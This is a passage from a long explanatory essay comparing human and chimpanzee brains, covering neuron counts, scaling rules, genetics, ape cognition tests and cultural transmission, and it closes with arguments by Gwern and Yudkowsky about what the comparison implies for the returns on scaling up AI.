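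These averages differ by a factor of 3.3, so "somewhat more than three times" is the safest description. Many writers round this to three. Those who say four usually start from weight. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), gives about 1.5 kg for humans and 400 g for chimpanzees, a ratio of 3.75, but her human figure comes from men, whose brains are larger on average than women's. "Three times" sometimes means three times the size expected of a primate with a human's body weight, rather than three times the size of a chimpanzee's brain.

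### Counting neurons

Textbooks long put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. When Herculano-Houzel looked for the source of this figure, she found that senior neuroscientists believed it but could not name one (*The Human Brain in Numbers*, 2009).

She and Roberto Lent had developed a faster way of counting. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* describes how it works. Researchers dissolve brain tissue in detergent, which leaves the cell nuclei intact in the liquid, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. They count the nuclei in a small sample under a microscope, then use a marker to find what fraction belongs to neurons. For example, if one hundred-thousandth of the liquid contains 500 nuclei, the tissue had 50 million cells, and if 40 per cent of the nuclei take up the marker, 20 million of those cells were neurons. A few kinds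 of neuron don't take it up, but they are too rare to affect the totals much.

With this method, Azevedo and colleagues (2009) found an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. About 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that makes up a tenth of the brain's weight. The cortical figure is uncertain. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and individuals within each study differed by a factor of about two or more.

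Nobody has done an equally complete count for chimpanzees, and the usual total of 28 billion neurons is a prediction from brain size. There are better data for the cortex, but they come from one animal. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, counted cells at 742 locations and estimated that the hemisphere's cortex had 3.7 billion neurons, which implies about 7.4 billion for both hemispheres. The method seems reliable, since Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, got similar results from three techniques in one chimpanzee's visual cortex.

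| | Human | Chimpanzee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume | about 1,350 ml | about 405 ml | 3.3 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 86 billion (measured) | 28 billion (predicted) | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 16 billion (measured) | 7.4 billion (estimated from one hemisphere) | 2.2 |

Humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which is surprising because the human cortex weighs about four times as much (about 1,230 g, compared with 290 g). The neuron ratio would be 2.8 if humans had 21 billion cortical neurons, and 1.4 if they had 10.2 billion. The human cortex therefore seems to have more tissue per neuron, and some of that tissue consists of connections.

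### A scaled-up primate brain

Brains of the same size can contain very different numbers of neurons. In rodents, larger brains have larger neurons, and brain mass grows with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is 35 times as heavy. In primates the power is about 1.06, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is only 11 times as heavy. A capybara, which is a rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75 g brain, while a capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52 g brain.

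Herculano-Houzel used the rule for other primates to predict that a primate brain weighing 1.5 kg would have 93 billion neurons, close to the 86 billion that humans have. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. She concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with a remarkable number of neurons packed in the usual primate way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published an interview with her, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014).

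The rule predicts the number of neurons in the whole brain much better than the number in the cortex. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons, but humans have about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, but it is a shortfall of about a third. The prediction for the whole brain is still close because the cerebellum contains four fifths of the neurons. Her finding is good evidence that humans did not evolve a new way of packing neurons into a brain, but it does not rule out changes in how the cortex is organised.

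By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla. Yet humans surpass gorillas in ability by much more than gorillas surpass baboons. She suggests that because neurons work in combination, ability might grow exponentially with their number, perhaps with a threshold. That would explain the larger gap, but neuron counts alone cannot confirm it, and humans may differ from gorillas in some other way that matters more.

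Neurons also use a lot of energy, about 6 kilocalories a day per billion, so a human brain needs about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the energy the body uses. Humans have 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees have, and a great ape would need about 350 extra kilocalories a day to support them. Herculano-Houzel thinks great apes could not find that much extra food on a raw diet, and that cooking allowed human ancestors to get the energy they needed.

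### Brain size relative to body size

Elephants and whales have larger brains than humans, and for decades the standard explanation was that they also have larger bodies to run. Harry Jerison's encephalization quotient, or EQ, compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for a mammal of its weight:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

Both masses are in grams. A 65 kg person should have a brain of about 194 g but has one of 1,350 g, which gives an EQ of 7.0. A 45 kg chimpanzee should have a brain of 152 g but has one of about 400 g, which gives an EQ of 2.6. *Why don’t apes have bigger brains?* (Yong, 2012) gives similar figures of seven and two.

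The quotient is obviously flawed, because if the same person gains 15 kg, their EQ drops to 6.1. A more serious problem is that capuchin monkeys have higher EQs than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The result also depends on which species are used to calculate the expected brain size. Human brains are seven times as large as expected when compared with mammals in general, and three times as large when compared with monkeys and apes. Compared with the primates that Herculano-Houzel sampled, they differ from the expected size by only 10 per cent. In *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011) suggest that great apes are the exception because they evolved unusually large bodies. If they are right, part of the human lead in EQ is due to the evolution of apes' bodies and is unrelated to cognition.

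### Does size explain the difference?

Elephants are a good test of the idea that intelligence depends mainly on the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, fewer than in a chimpanzee's cortex alone. The prediction therefore failed for the whole brain but may still hold for the cortex. Limiting it to the cortex is reasonable, since the cortex is heavily involved in reasoning, but the revised claim is weaker support for the idea than a correct prediction would have been.

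Some whales have brains of 5 to 10 kg, according to *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains*. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, well above the highest of the three human averages. If that estimate is right, cortical neurons alone can't explain why humans build things and whales don't. Whales also have no hands and can't light fires under water, so their lack of technology isn't a fair measure of their intelligence.

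Crows and parrots are clever animals with tiny brains. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is about four times heavier. This counts against brain size as a measure of intelligence but fits neuron number well. However, ravens have matched great apes on a test of self-control, although a raven has only about a sixth as many forebrain neurons as a chimpanzee has in its cortex.

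Herculano-Houzel estimates from braincases that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, which is within the modern human range. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago without building cities, but *Homo sapiens* had not built any by then either. Neanderthals are a counterexample to the idea that neuron count explains human abilities only if they lacked some ability that our ancestors of the time had, which is hard to establish from bones and tools.

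*Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago and had a braincase of about 420 ml, close to the chimpanzee average. Excavators found stone tools in the same cave deposits as its bones. It probably made them, which would mean that a chimpanzee-sized brain was enough for flaking stone, at least in a hominin with suitable hands and ancestors who already had the technique. The organisation of its brain may also have mattered.

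Among living people, brain size is only weakly related to intelligence test scores. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, which means that brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Different analyses of the data, some more defensible than others, gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. Men have larger brains than women, yet *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports little or no difference in their average scores.

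Whatever makes slightly larger human brains slightly better at tests does not explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, say 120 ml, should score 3.6 IQ points higher. A chimpanzee's brain is about eight standard deviations smaller than the human average, so the same relationship would predict a loss of only 28 points, but nobody thinks a chimpanzee is comparable to a person with an IQ of 72.

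Within a species, larger brains may not contain more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found that mice with more brain cells had smaller cells, so brain size did not reflect the number of cells. But *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* (Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues, 2019) found that guppies bred for larger brains did gain neurons. The guppies are probably the better model for human ancestors, because evolution selects over many generations, while the mouse result is more useful for explaining why differences in brain size between two living people mean so little.

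### Connections and development

Some parts of the human cortex expanded more than others. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites a computer comparison of brain shapes in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and parts of the temporal lobes had grown most. In older measurements, the prefrontal region made up nearly 30 per cent of the cortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) found a smaller difference using newer scans. The region's share of grey matter, where the cell bodies are, was up to 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, and its share of white matter, the long fibres between areas, was up to 1.7 times as large.

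Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues disagree that the prefrontal region is special. They found that its share of cortical neurons did not grow during human evolution, as reported in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016). Both results could be correct, because a region can take up more space without having a larger share of the neurons, and the extra space would then hold connections. *Spatial organization of neurons in the frontal pole* (Semendeferi and colleagues, 2011) provides evidence of this in the frontal lobes, where humans have wider columns of cells than other apes and more room for fibres between them. This fits the low density of neurons in the human cortex as a whole. It is much less clear what the additional connections do.

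Human brains also take longer to develop. Researchers can grow small pieces of brain-like tissue, called organoids, from the stem cells of both species. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports that one phase of division in the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human organoids and 12.8 in chimpanzee ones. It argues that small changes in the timing of gene activity could have extended growth before birth and produced a larger brain on the same primate plan. In 2012 Daniel Miller and colleagues found that the insulation of cortical nerve fibres finishes at about sexual maturity in chimpanzees but continues into early adulthood in humans. This gives experience more time to shape human brains.

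### Human genes in other animals

Yoo and colleagues, who sequenced the complete ape genomes, name several human-specific genes that other researchers had linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex. These genes arose when a stretch of DNA was copied and the copy changed. Researchers have put some of them into other animals.

In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues gave mouse embryos the human-specific gene *ARHGAP11B*. The embryos produced more of the cells that make neurons, and in some of them the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice, began to fold. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues did the same in fetal marmosets, which are small monkeys, and their cortex became larger and more folded. Cécile Charrier and colleagues showed in 2012 that mouse neurons carrying another human-specific gene, *SRGAP2C*, grow more of the tiny spines where they receive signals from other neurons.

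Other changes affect the DNA switches that control when and where a shared gene is active. In 2015 Lomax Boyd and colleagues tested the human and chimpanzee versions of one switch in mouse embryos, and the embryos with the human version grew brains about 12 per cent larger. Geneticists find candidates by looking for stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast in humans. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* refines the search by comparing several people and several apes of each kind, which helps separate differences between species from differences between individuals.

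These experiments show that a single human gene or genetic switch can enlarge a brain or change its wiring. They don't show how much each one contributed to brain evolution in human ancestors, where hundreds of changes acted together, or that a mouse with a larger cortex thinks more like a human.

### The 99 per cent figure

The popular claim that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99 per cent of their DNA is true only when geneticists count the differing letters in the parts of the two genomes that line up well. In those parts, about 12 letters in every 1,000 differ, so the sequences are about 98.8 per cent identical. Some writers round this down to 98 and others round it up to 99. Comparisons of proteins also gave about 99 per cent, as early as 1975.

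Now suppose that one stretch also has 35 extra letters. Similarity hardly changes if they count as a single change, but it falls to about 95 per cent if every letter counts. Roy Britten got roughly that figure in 2002 by counting inserted and deleted letters. Both methods are valid, but the first measures how many changes occurred and the second measures how many letters differ.

Both methods leave out DNA that is hard to line up. The complete genomes published in 2025 made much of it readable, and Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome had no one-to-one match in another's. That range covers several ape species, so it isn't the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Not all of this DNA is new. Much of it is repeated sequence that has moved, multiplied or changed quickly, and some is DNA that the software can't line up. Yet the same genomes contain counterparts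 of at least 99 per cent of human genes.

The neglected regions also include duplicated stretches of DNA like those that produced *SRGAP2C* and *ARHGAP11B*. Comparisons limited to DNA that matches one to one tend to miss these genes.

The percentage, however it is calculated, doesn't measure how differently two animals work. Even 1.2 per cent of three billion letters is 36 million differences. Most of them probably do nothing, but one changed letter in a haemoglobin gene is enough to cause sickle cell disease. Small changes in growth can also have large effects. If the cells that produce neurons divide one extra time before they start producing them, the number of these cells doubles. Two extra divisions would quadruple it, which would more than account for the threefold difference in neurons between humans and chimpanzees. A small genetic change can therefore produce a large difference in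 the brain, but the percentage doesn't show whether one did.

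## How much of the human advantage comes from individual brains, and how much from culture?

Adult humans and wild chimpanzees differ in their upbringing as well as their brains. Psychologists have tried to separate the two influences by testing children too young to have learnt much from their culture, and by looking for mental tasks on which chimpanzees match or beat people.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

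*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tests two explanations of human abilities. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, a larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, small children have special skills for learning from other people, and they develop most other human abilities by using those skills to absorb what their group already knows. If so, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

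They gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Hopkins and colleagues later used to study heritability, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year. Everyone did 16 tasks, which took a total of three to five hours over several days. The ten physical tasks included raking in a reward with a stick, and the six social ones included using a person's cues to find a reward and copying a solution they had just watched. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

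| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (what others see and intend) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The general intelligence hypothesis predicts that children should lead by a similar margin in both halves of the table. They led only in the social half, which Herrmann and colleagues took as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

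However, the averages depend heavily on two tasks. Social learning was a single task with three trials, but it makes up a third of the social score and accounts for about two thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees. The tie on causality depends on one trial with a stick, in which 74 per cent of chimpanzees and 23 per cent of children succeeded. On the other three causal tasks, the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and suggested an alternative explanation, that humans may be better at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

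The battery may also be poor at detecting general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that they scored much like apes. Ravens also scored about as well as great apes on a similar battery, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020). If the test barely distinguishes macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on its physical half is weak evidence that chimpanzees and toddlers have equal general ability.

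### Unfinished adults and human testers

In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues compared toddlers, who were still developing, with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study by Victoria Wobber and colleagues that compared 48 children with 49 young apes, all aged two to four. The children did better on social tasks at every age. On physical tasks, the two groups did equally well at age two, but then the children improved and the apes did not. So the 2007 tie on physical tasks was partly a result of the children's age.

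Both hypotheses can explain why the children pulled ahead. The children may have learnt about the physical world from adults, or their larger brains may have been maturing. Testing older children doesn't help decide between the hypotheses, because each extra year brings more brain growth and more teaching.

Another objection is that every experimenter was human, so the children dealt with their own species and the apes did not. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no evidence that apes do better with ape partners. The apes were also bolder than the children during testing, and an ape's boldness didn't correlate with its social score. This is good evidence against shyness as the explanation, but apes may still find human signals harder to read. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, presumably because people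 have bred them to live with humans, and few would conclude from this that dogs are closer to having a human kind of culture.

Later experiments have also narrowed the social gap. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that chimpanzees look towards where someone wrongly believes an object is, even though they know it has gone, and that they direct information to group members who lack it. These findings do not reduce the children's most striking advantage in 2007, which was in copying a solution.

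### Ayumu and the flashing numerals

In 2007 a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to beat people at a basic mental task, which should not happen if larger brains made people better at every kind of thinking. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa describe teaching three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals.

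According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, the young chimpanzee Ayumu and the nine university students he competed against all got about 80 per cent right when the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent while Ayumu stayed near 80. His mother, Ai, did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have better working memory for numerals than human adults.

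But each chimpanzee had ten test sessions after long training on easier versions, while each student had one session of 50 trials. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched Ayumu after practice. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* reports that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students, who beat him.

In *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan turned the test into an online game. About 170 people played it, and the best 66 came within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score with five numerals. Their version was slightly easier because the numerals always ran in sequence from 1. People did much worse with more numerals. The best player at nine numerals got 18 per cent of trials right, whereas chimpanzees have reportedly got 80 per cent right with eight. None of these players had practised as much as Ayumu,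 so it is unclear whether people could match him on the longer sequences.

Read and colleagues doubt that the task measures working memory, because a player can briefly remember an image of the screen without having to work on the information. They estimate that chimpanzees can hold two items in working memory, give or take one. Part of their evidence comes from wild chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea, who crack a nut by putting it on a loose stone and hitting it with another. A quarter of them never learn to do this, although they watch others do it every day. Some put the nut on the stone and hit it with a fist, as if they could keep only two of the three objects in mind. In the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as fixed anvils, every chimpanzee learns.

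That estimate is probably too low for the best chimpanzees. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best remembered at least four. Read and colleagues object that the experimenters compared the best chimpanzees with average children.

At least one young chimpanzee could take in a briefly shown display better than human adults who had not practised, and perhaps better than any human adult when the display had seven or more numerals. But there is no good evidence that chimpanzees in general have better working memory than people, and on most other tasks they seem to have less.

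### Did humans trade memory for language?

Tetsuro Matsuzawa used the cognitive trade-off hypothesis to explain Ayumu's success. He thinks the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had this kind of snapshot memory, and that the human line lost it because a brain of limited size needed room for language. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports that he suggested wild chimpanzees need such memory to see at a glance where enemies are in the bush or which figs are ripe.

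If two ordinary students can acquire the skill with practice, their ancestors can't have lost it completely. The human brain also tripled in size, so it is less likely to have lacked room for the skill, though it may have at some earlier stage. If chimpanzees really are better at it, their lineage may have gained the ability after splitting from the human one.

Matsuzawa also suggested that people do badly because the meanings they attach to numerals burden their memory. If so, they should do better without numerals. Roberts and Quillinan tested this with colours, arrows and arbitrary symbols, and players did about 10 per cent worse than with numerals, though unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference.

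Language may be part of why people remember more than chimpanzees. The usual figure for human working memory is seven items, but it falls to about four when people can't use strategies such as silently repeating words to themselves. Some of what looks like better memory may therefore depend on language, which people learn from others.

### Know-how that nobody worked out alone

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe most of their competence to know-how they inherit from others and often don't understand. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had always found enough to eat. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from nardoo, a kind of fern, and the explorers worked out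 for themselves how to gather and grind it. They ate a lot of it but still grew weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Henrich thinks the explorers left out the steps that made it safe. Burke and Wills died, but King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

The explorers' brains were as good as their hosts', so the difference came from what each group had learnt. This is strong evidence that human intelligence is not enough for survival without local knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because everyone at Cooper Creek was human, and a chimpanzee living there would presumably never have learnt the recipe.

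People can also improve things they don't understand. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) cites an experiment in which successive participants made a wheel run faster without coming to understand the physics. Selecting and copying whatever worked best was enough.

Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists behind the 2007 comparison, has proposed that humans learn from each other so well because of what he calls shared intentionality. This is the ability and the wish to pursue a goal together with someone and to attend to the same thing, with each person aware that the other is doing so. Babies begin to share attention at about nine months. Tomasello accepts that chimpanzees understand what others want and see, but thinks they rarely use this understanding to pursue a goal together. Read and colleagues cite a 2013 review that found little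 if any convincing evidence of fully shared attention in chimpanzees.

A child who shares attention with an adult can tell that a demonstration is meant for her and that she should copy even the steps that seem pointless. Such a learner would have kept every step of the nardoo recipe. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* cites an experiment in which preschool children copied actions more exactly when an adult presented them as a convention rather than as a way to get a result.

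### Why accurate copying matters

*Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* uses the term "ratchet effect" for the accumulation of useful changes in a culture. These changes accumulate only if people improve skills faster than they lose them.

Suppose that each person who has a skill passes it to one successor, who copies it correctly with probability p. Counting the inventor, the expected number of people who will have the skill before someone gets it wrong is:

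1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

When copying a skill succeeds 90 per cent of the time, an average of 10 people hold the skill before it is lost. At 95 per cent the average is 20, and at 99 per cent it is 100. If each holder also has a 5 per cent chance of improving the skill, the average number of improvements is 0.5, 1 and 5 respectively. A small gain in copying accuracy can therefore determine whether a skill is usually lost before anyone improves it.

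Longer recipes are harder to pass on intact. If a learner gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all 50 steps of a recipe right is 61 per cent, and the expected chain of transmission is two or three people. At 99.9 per cent per step, it is about 20. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) discusses the possibility that humans and other animals differ in how they recognise and remember sequences. Such a difference would matter a great deal for recipes with many steps.

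In 2012 Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland simulated a population that could invent, modify, combine or lose cultural traits. The rate of loss represented how accurately people copied. Even small improvements in accuracy made the population's stock of traits grow steadily more complex. Combining and modifying traits had less effect, and the rate of new inventions hardly mattered.

The simulations support the idea that a small mental difference could have large cultural results, but Lewis and Laland chose the rates rather than measuring them in people or chimpanzees. Their model also doesn't explain what makes copying accurate, which could be language, patience, shared attention or a larger brain. In another model, from *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, the accuracy needed for large brains and social learning to evolve depended on how individuals learnt at the start. Accuracy above 85 per cent was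 enough under many conditions if most individuals already learnt from each other, but it had to be nearly perfect if most learnt alone.

Accurate copying also matters less when each expert has several pupils. If every expert has two pupils and each pupil has a 60 per cent chance of learning the skill, an expert leaves 1.2 successors on average, so the skill can spread. Experiments support both points. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* (2024) reviews studies in which chains of people copied and changed objects such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (2023) models pupils who also learn for themselves, and suggests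 that transmission depends on both teaching and individual learning.

### Culture in other animals

Chimpanzees can apparently copy skills they could not have invented alone, though some researchers used to think otherwise. In 2024 Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested this with a puzzle box at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learnt how to do it.

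In the same year, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result in bumblebees. Untrained bees failed to open a two-step box over many days, but some learnt to do it from trained companions. Learning something too hard to invent evidently doesn't require a large brain, since a bee's is tiny. In both experiments, though, humans supplied the original solution. The results show that these animals can pass on a difficult skill, but not that they would build on it.

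Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic links between wild chimpanzee populations with the tools each population uses. Populations that use sets of several tools tended to share ancestry through past migration, which suggests that females moving between groups carried complex techniques with them. The evidence is only a correlation, and nobody watched the techniques develop.

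Homing pigeons come closer to cumulative culture. When experimenters repeatedly replace the more experienced bird in a pair with a naive one, the route home gets straighter from pair to pair. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this with simulated birds that don't think and don't communicate in any sophisticated way. But a route can't get shorter than a straight line. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, so that one invention creates new problems and materials for the next. Open-endedness seems to describe the difference better than cumulative culture alone. Becoming open-ended could also be the kind of one-time gain that Vinding has in mind.

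### Why the shares can't be added

The human advantage can be split into shares, say 30 per cent from brains and 70 per cent from culture, only if each contributes a fixed amount regardless of the other. The following invented scores for what an individual can achieve illustrate this.

| | Little culture | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | 1 | 2 |
| Human brain | 3 | 100 |

The first and last scores differ by 99 points. If the brain changes first, it adds 2 points and culture then adds 97. If culture comes first, it adds 1 point and the brain then adds 98. Both calculations are correct, so which cause appears to matter more depends on the order in which they are added.

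Ayumu is a chimpanzee who acquired some human culture. People taught him the order of nine numerals, which no wild chimpanzee has invented. A child who learns the same numerals can go on to arithmetic and algebra. Nobody can ethically raise a child without any culture, so we can only guess how well a human brain would do on its own. The explorers at Cooper Creek are a poor substitute for such a child because they had grown up with a rich culture of a different kind.

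Brains and culture may also have shaped each other during evolution. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested Sumatran and Bornean orangutans living in similar conditions in zoos. In the wild, Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones and have more chances to learn from each other. The Sumatran orangutans in zoos were better at solving problems, as one would expect if natural selection for social learning had improved individual learning too. Two species differ in many ways, so one comparison can't establish the cause. If this explanation is right, though, part of what an individual brain can do alone evolved because earlier generations learned from each other.

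## What does the comparison say about the returns on scaling up AI?

Two well-known arguments use the human brain to estimate the cognitive returns on scaling up AI, but their premises conflict. According to the first, the human brain is an enlarged but otherwise ordinary primate brain, so size alone must have produced humans' new abilities, and larger AI models should gain new abilities in the same way. According to the second, most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the brain's algorithms, its methods of processing information, because evolution could have enlarged the brain much faster if size had been enough.

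### The case for scale alone

The first argument appears in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the writer Gwern published in 2020, soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, but much the same design. It could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Gwern saw this as support for the "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once engineers have a design that works at any size, they can train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Powerful networks would be scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains resemble "scaled-up primate brains".

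Gwern also explains how size could produce a new ability. Researchers can measure a language model's prediction errors in bits per character. In Gwern's rough figures, random guessing has an error of 8 bits, and a model that has learned how common each letter is has an error of about 5. Learning to spell lowers this to 3 or 4, and sentences begin to make sense at around 2. People score about 0.7. A model that always matches "he" or "she" to the right name has an error less than 0.02 bits lower than one that guesses, but any reader would notice the difference. The last small gains in prediction therefore require most of what people call understanding. Gwern suggests that large brains may be useful in a similar way. Chimpanzees handle many everyday activities about as well as people do, and the extra brain may be worth having only for rare decisions in which a single mistake can be fatal.

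This makes it plausible that scale can bring new abilities, but nearly all the evidence comes from neural networks, and the brain comparison takes up one sentence. Herculano-Houzel (2012) uses the same description in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* to refer to the number of cells. Miller et al. (2019) question a related finding, that the human brain is only 10 per cent heavier than expected for a primate of human size. That calculation treats species as independent data points, although they share traits through common ancestry. Even a perfect match in cell numbers would reveal little about algorithms, because the same number of neurons can compute different things when wired differently.

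Gwern attributes a weaker hypothesis to DeepMind. On this view, researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of a mammal's brain before they can scale that part up. A human-level system is then a rat-level system with more of everything. Supporters of both hypotheses can agree that humans are scaled-up animals. They disagree about how much engineers must invent before scaling works, and the brain comparison doesn't settle that.

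### Why the brain grew

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, accepts that a human brain looks like a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, with a larger prefrontal cortex and an unknown number of smaller changes. He still attributes most of the difference in ability to algorithms. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so he thinks humans would have evolved much faster if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce them. The arithmetic supports his point about speed, since a brain that grew by 0.1 per cent per generation would more than triple in size in about 1,200 generations, or 24,000 years. Hominin brains took some two million years to grow that much.

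To explain why the brain grew at all if its algorithms were improving, Yudkowsky starts with the body's energy budget. An animal can use a unit of energy for its brain or for, say, its immune system. If one more unit did much more for survival and reproduction in the immune system, selection would favour animals that moved energy there from the brain. The benefit of each further unit would shrink as more energy moved, so a species near equilibrium should gain roughly the same fitness from one more unit wherever it goes.

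Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work on 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. The species could then evolve a smaller brain and use less energy on thinking. Yudkowsky expects this outcome if more thinking would not help the species, perhaps because it already outwits the deer it hunts.

He also expects it if more neurons would add little thinking. To illustrate this, he imagines meals that each need a bun and a hot dog. Every bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Nine meals take 9 + 45 = 54 units. Even if buns took no work, ten hot dogs would take 55 units, so 54 units still wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal.

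Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that extra brain tissue was still improving thinking and that extra thinking was still improving fitness. Better algorithms must have made a larger brain more valuable, so brains evolved to use more energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

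A simple model, not Yudkowsky's, helps check this step. Let s be the energy the brain uses and k the efficiency of its algorithms, so the brain does k × s units of thinking. Suppose each unit of energy is worth a fixed amount, c, elsewhere in the body.

| Fitness benefit of thinking | Best brain size | Effect of making k four times as large |
|---|---|---|
| log(ks), the natural logarithm | 1/c | brain stays the same size |
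| 2√(ks) | k/c² | brain becomes four times as large |

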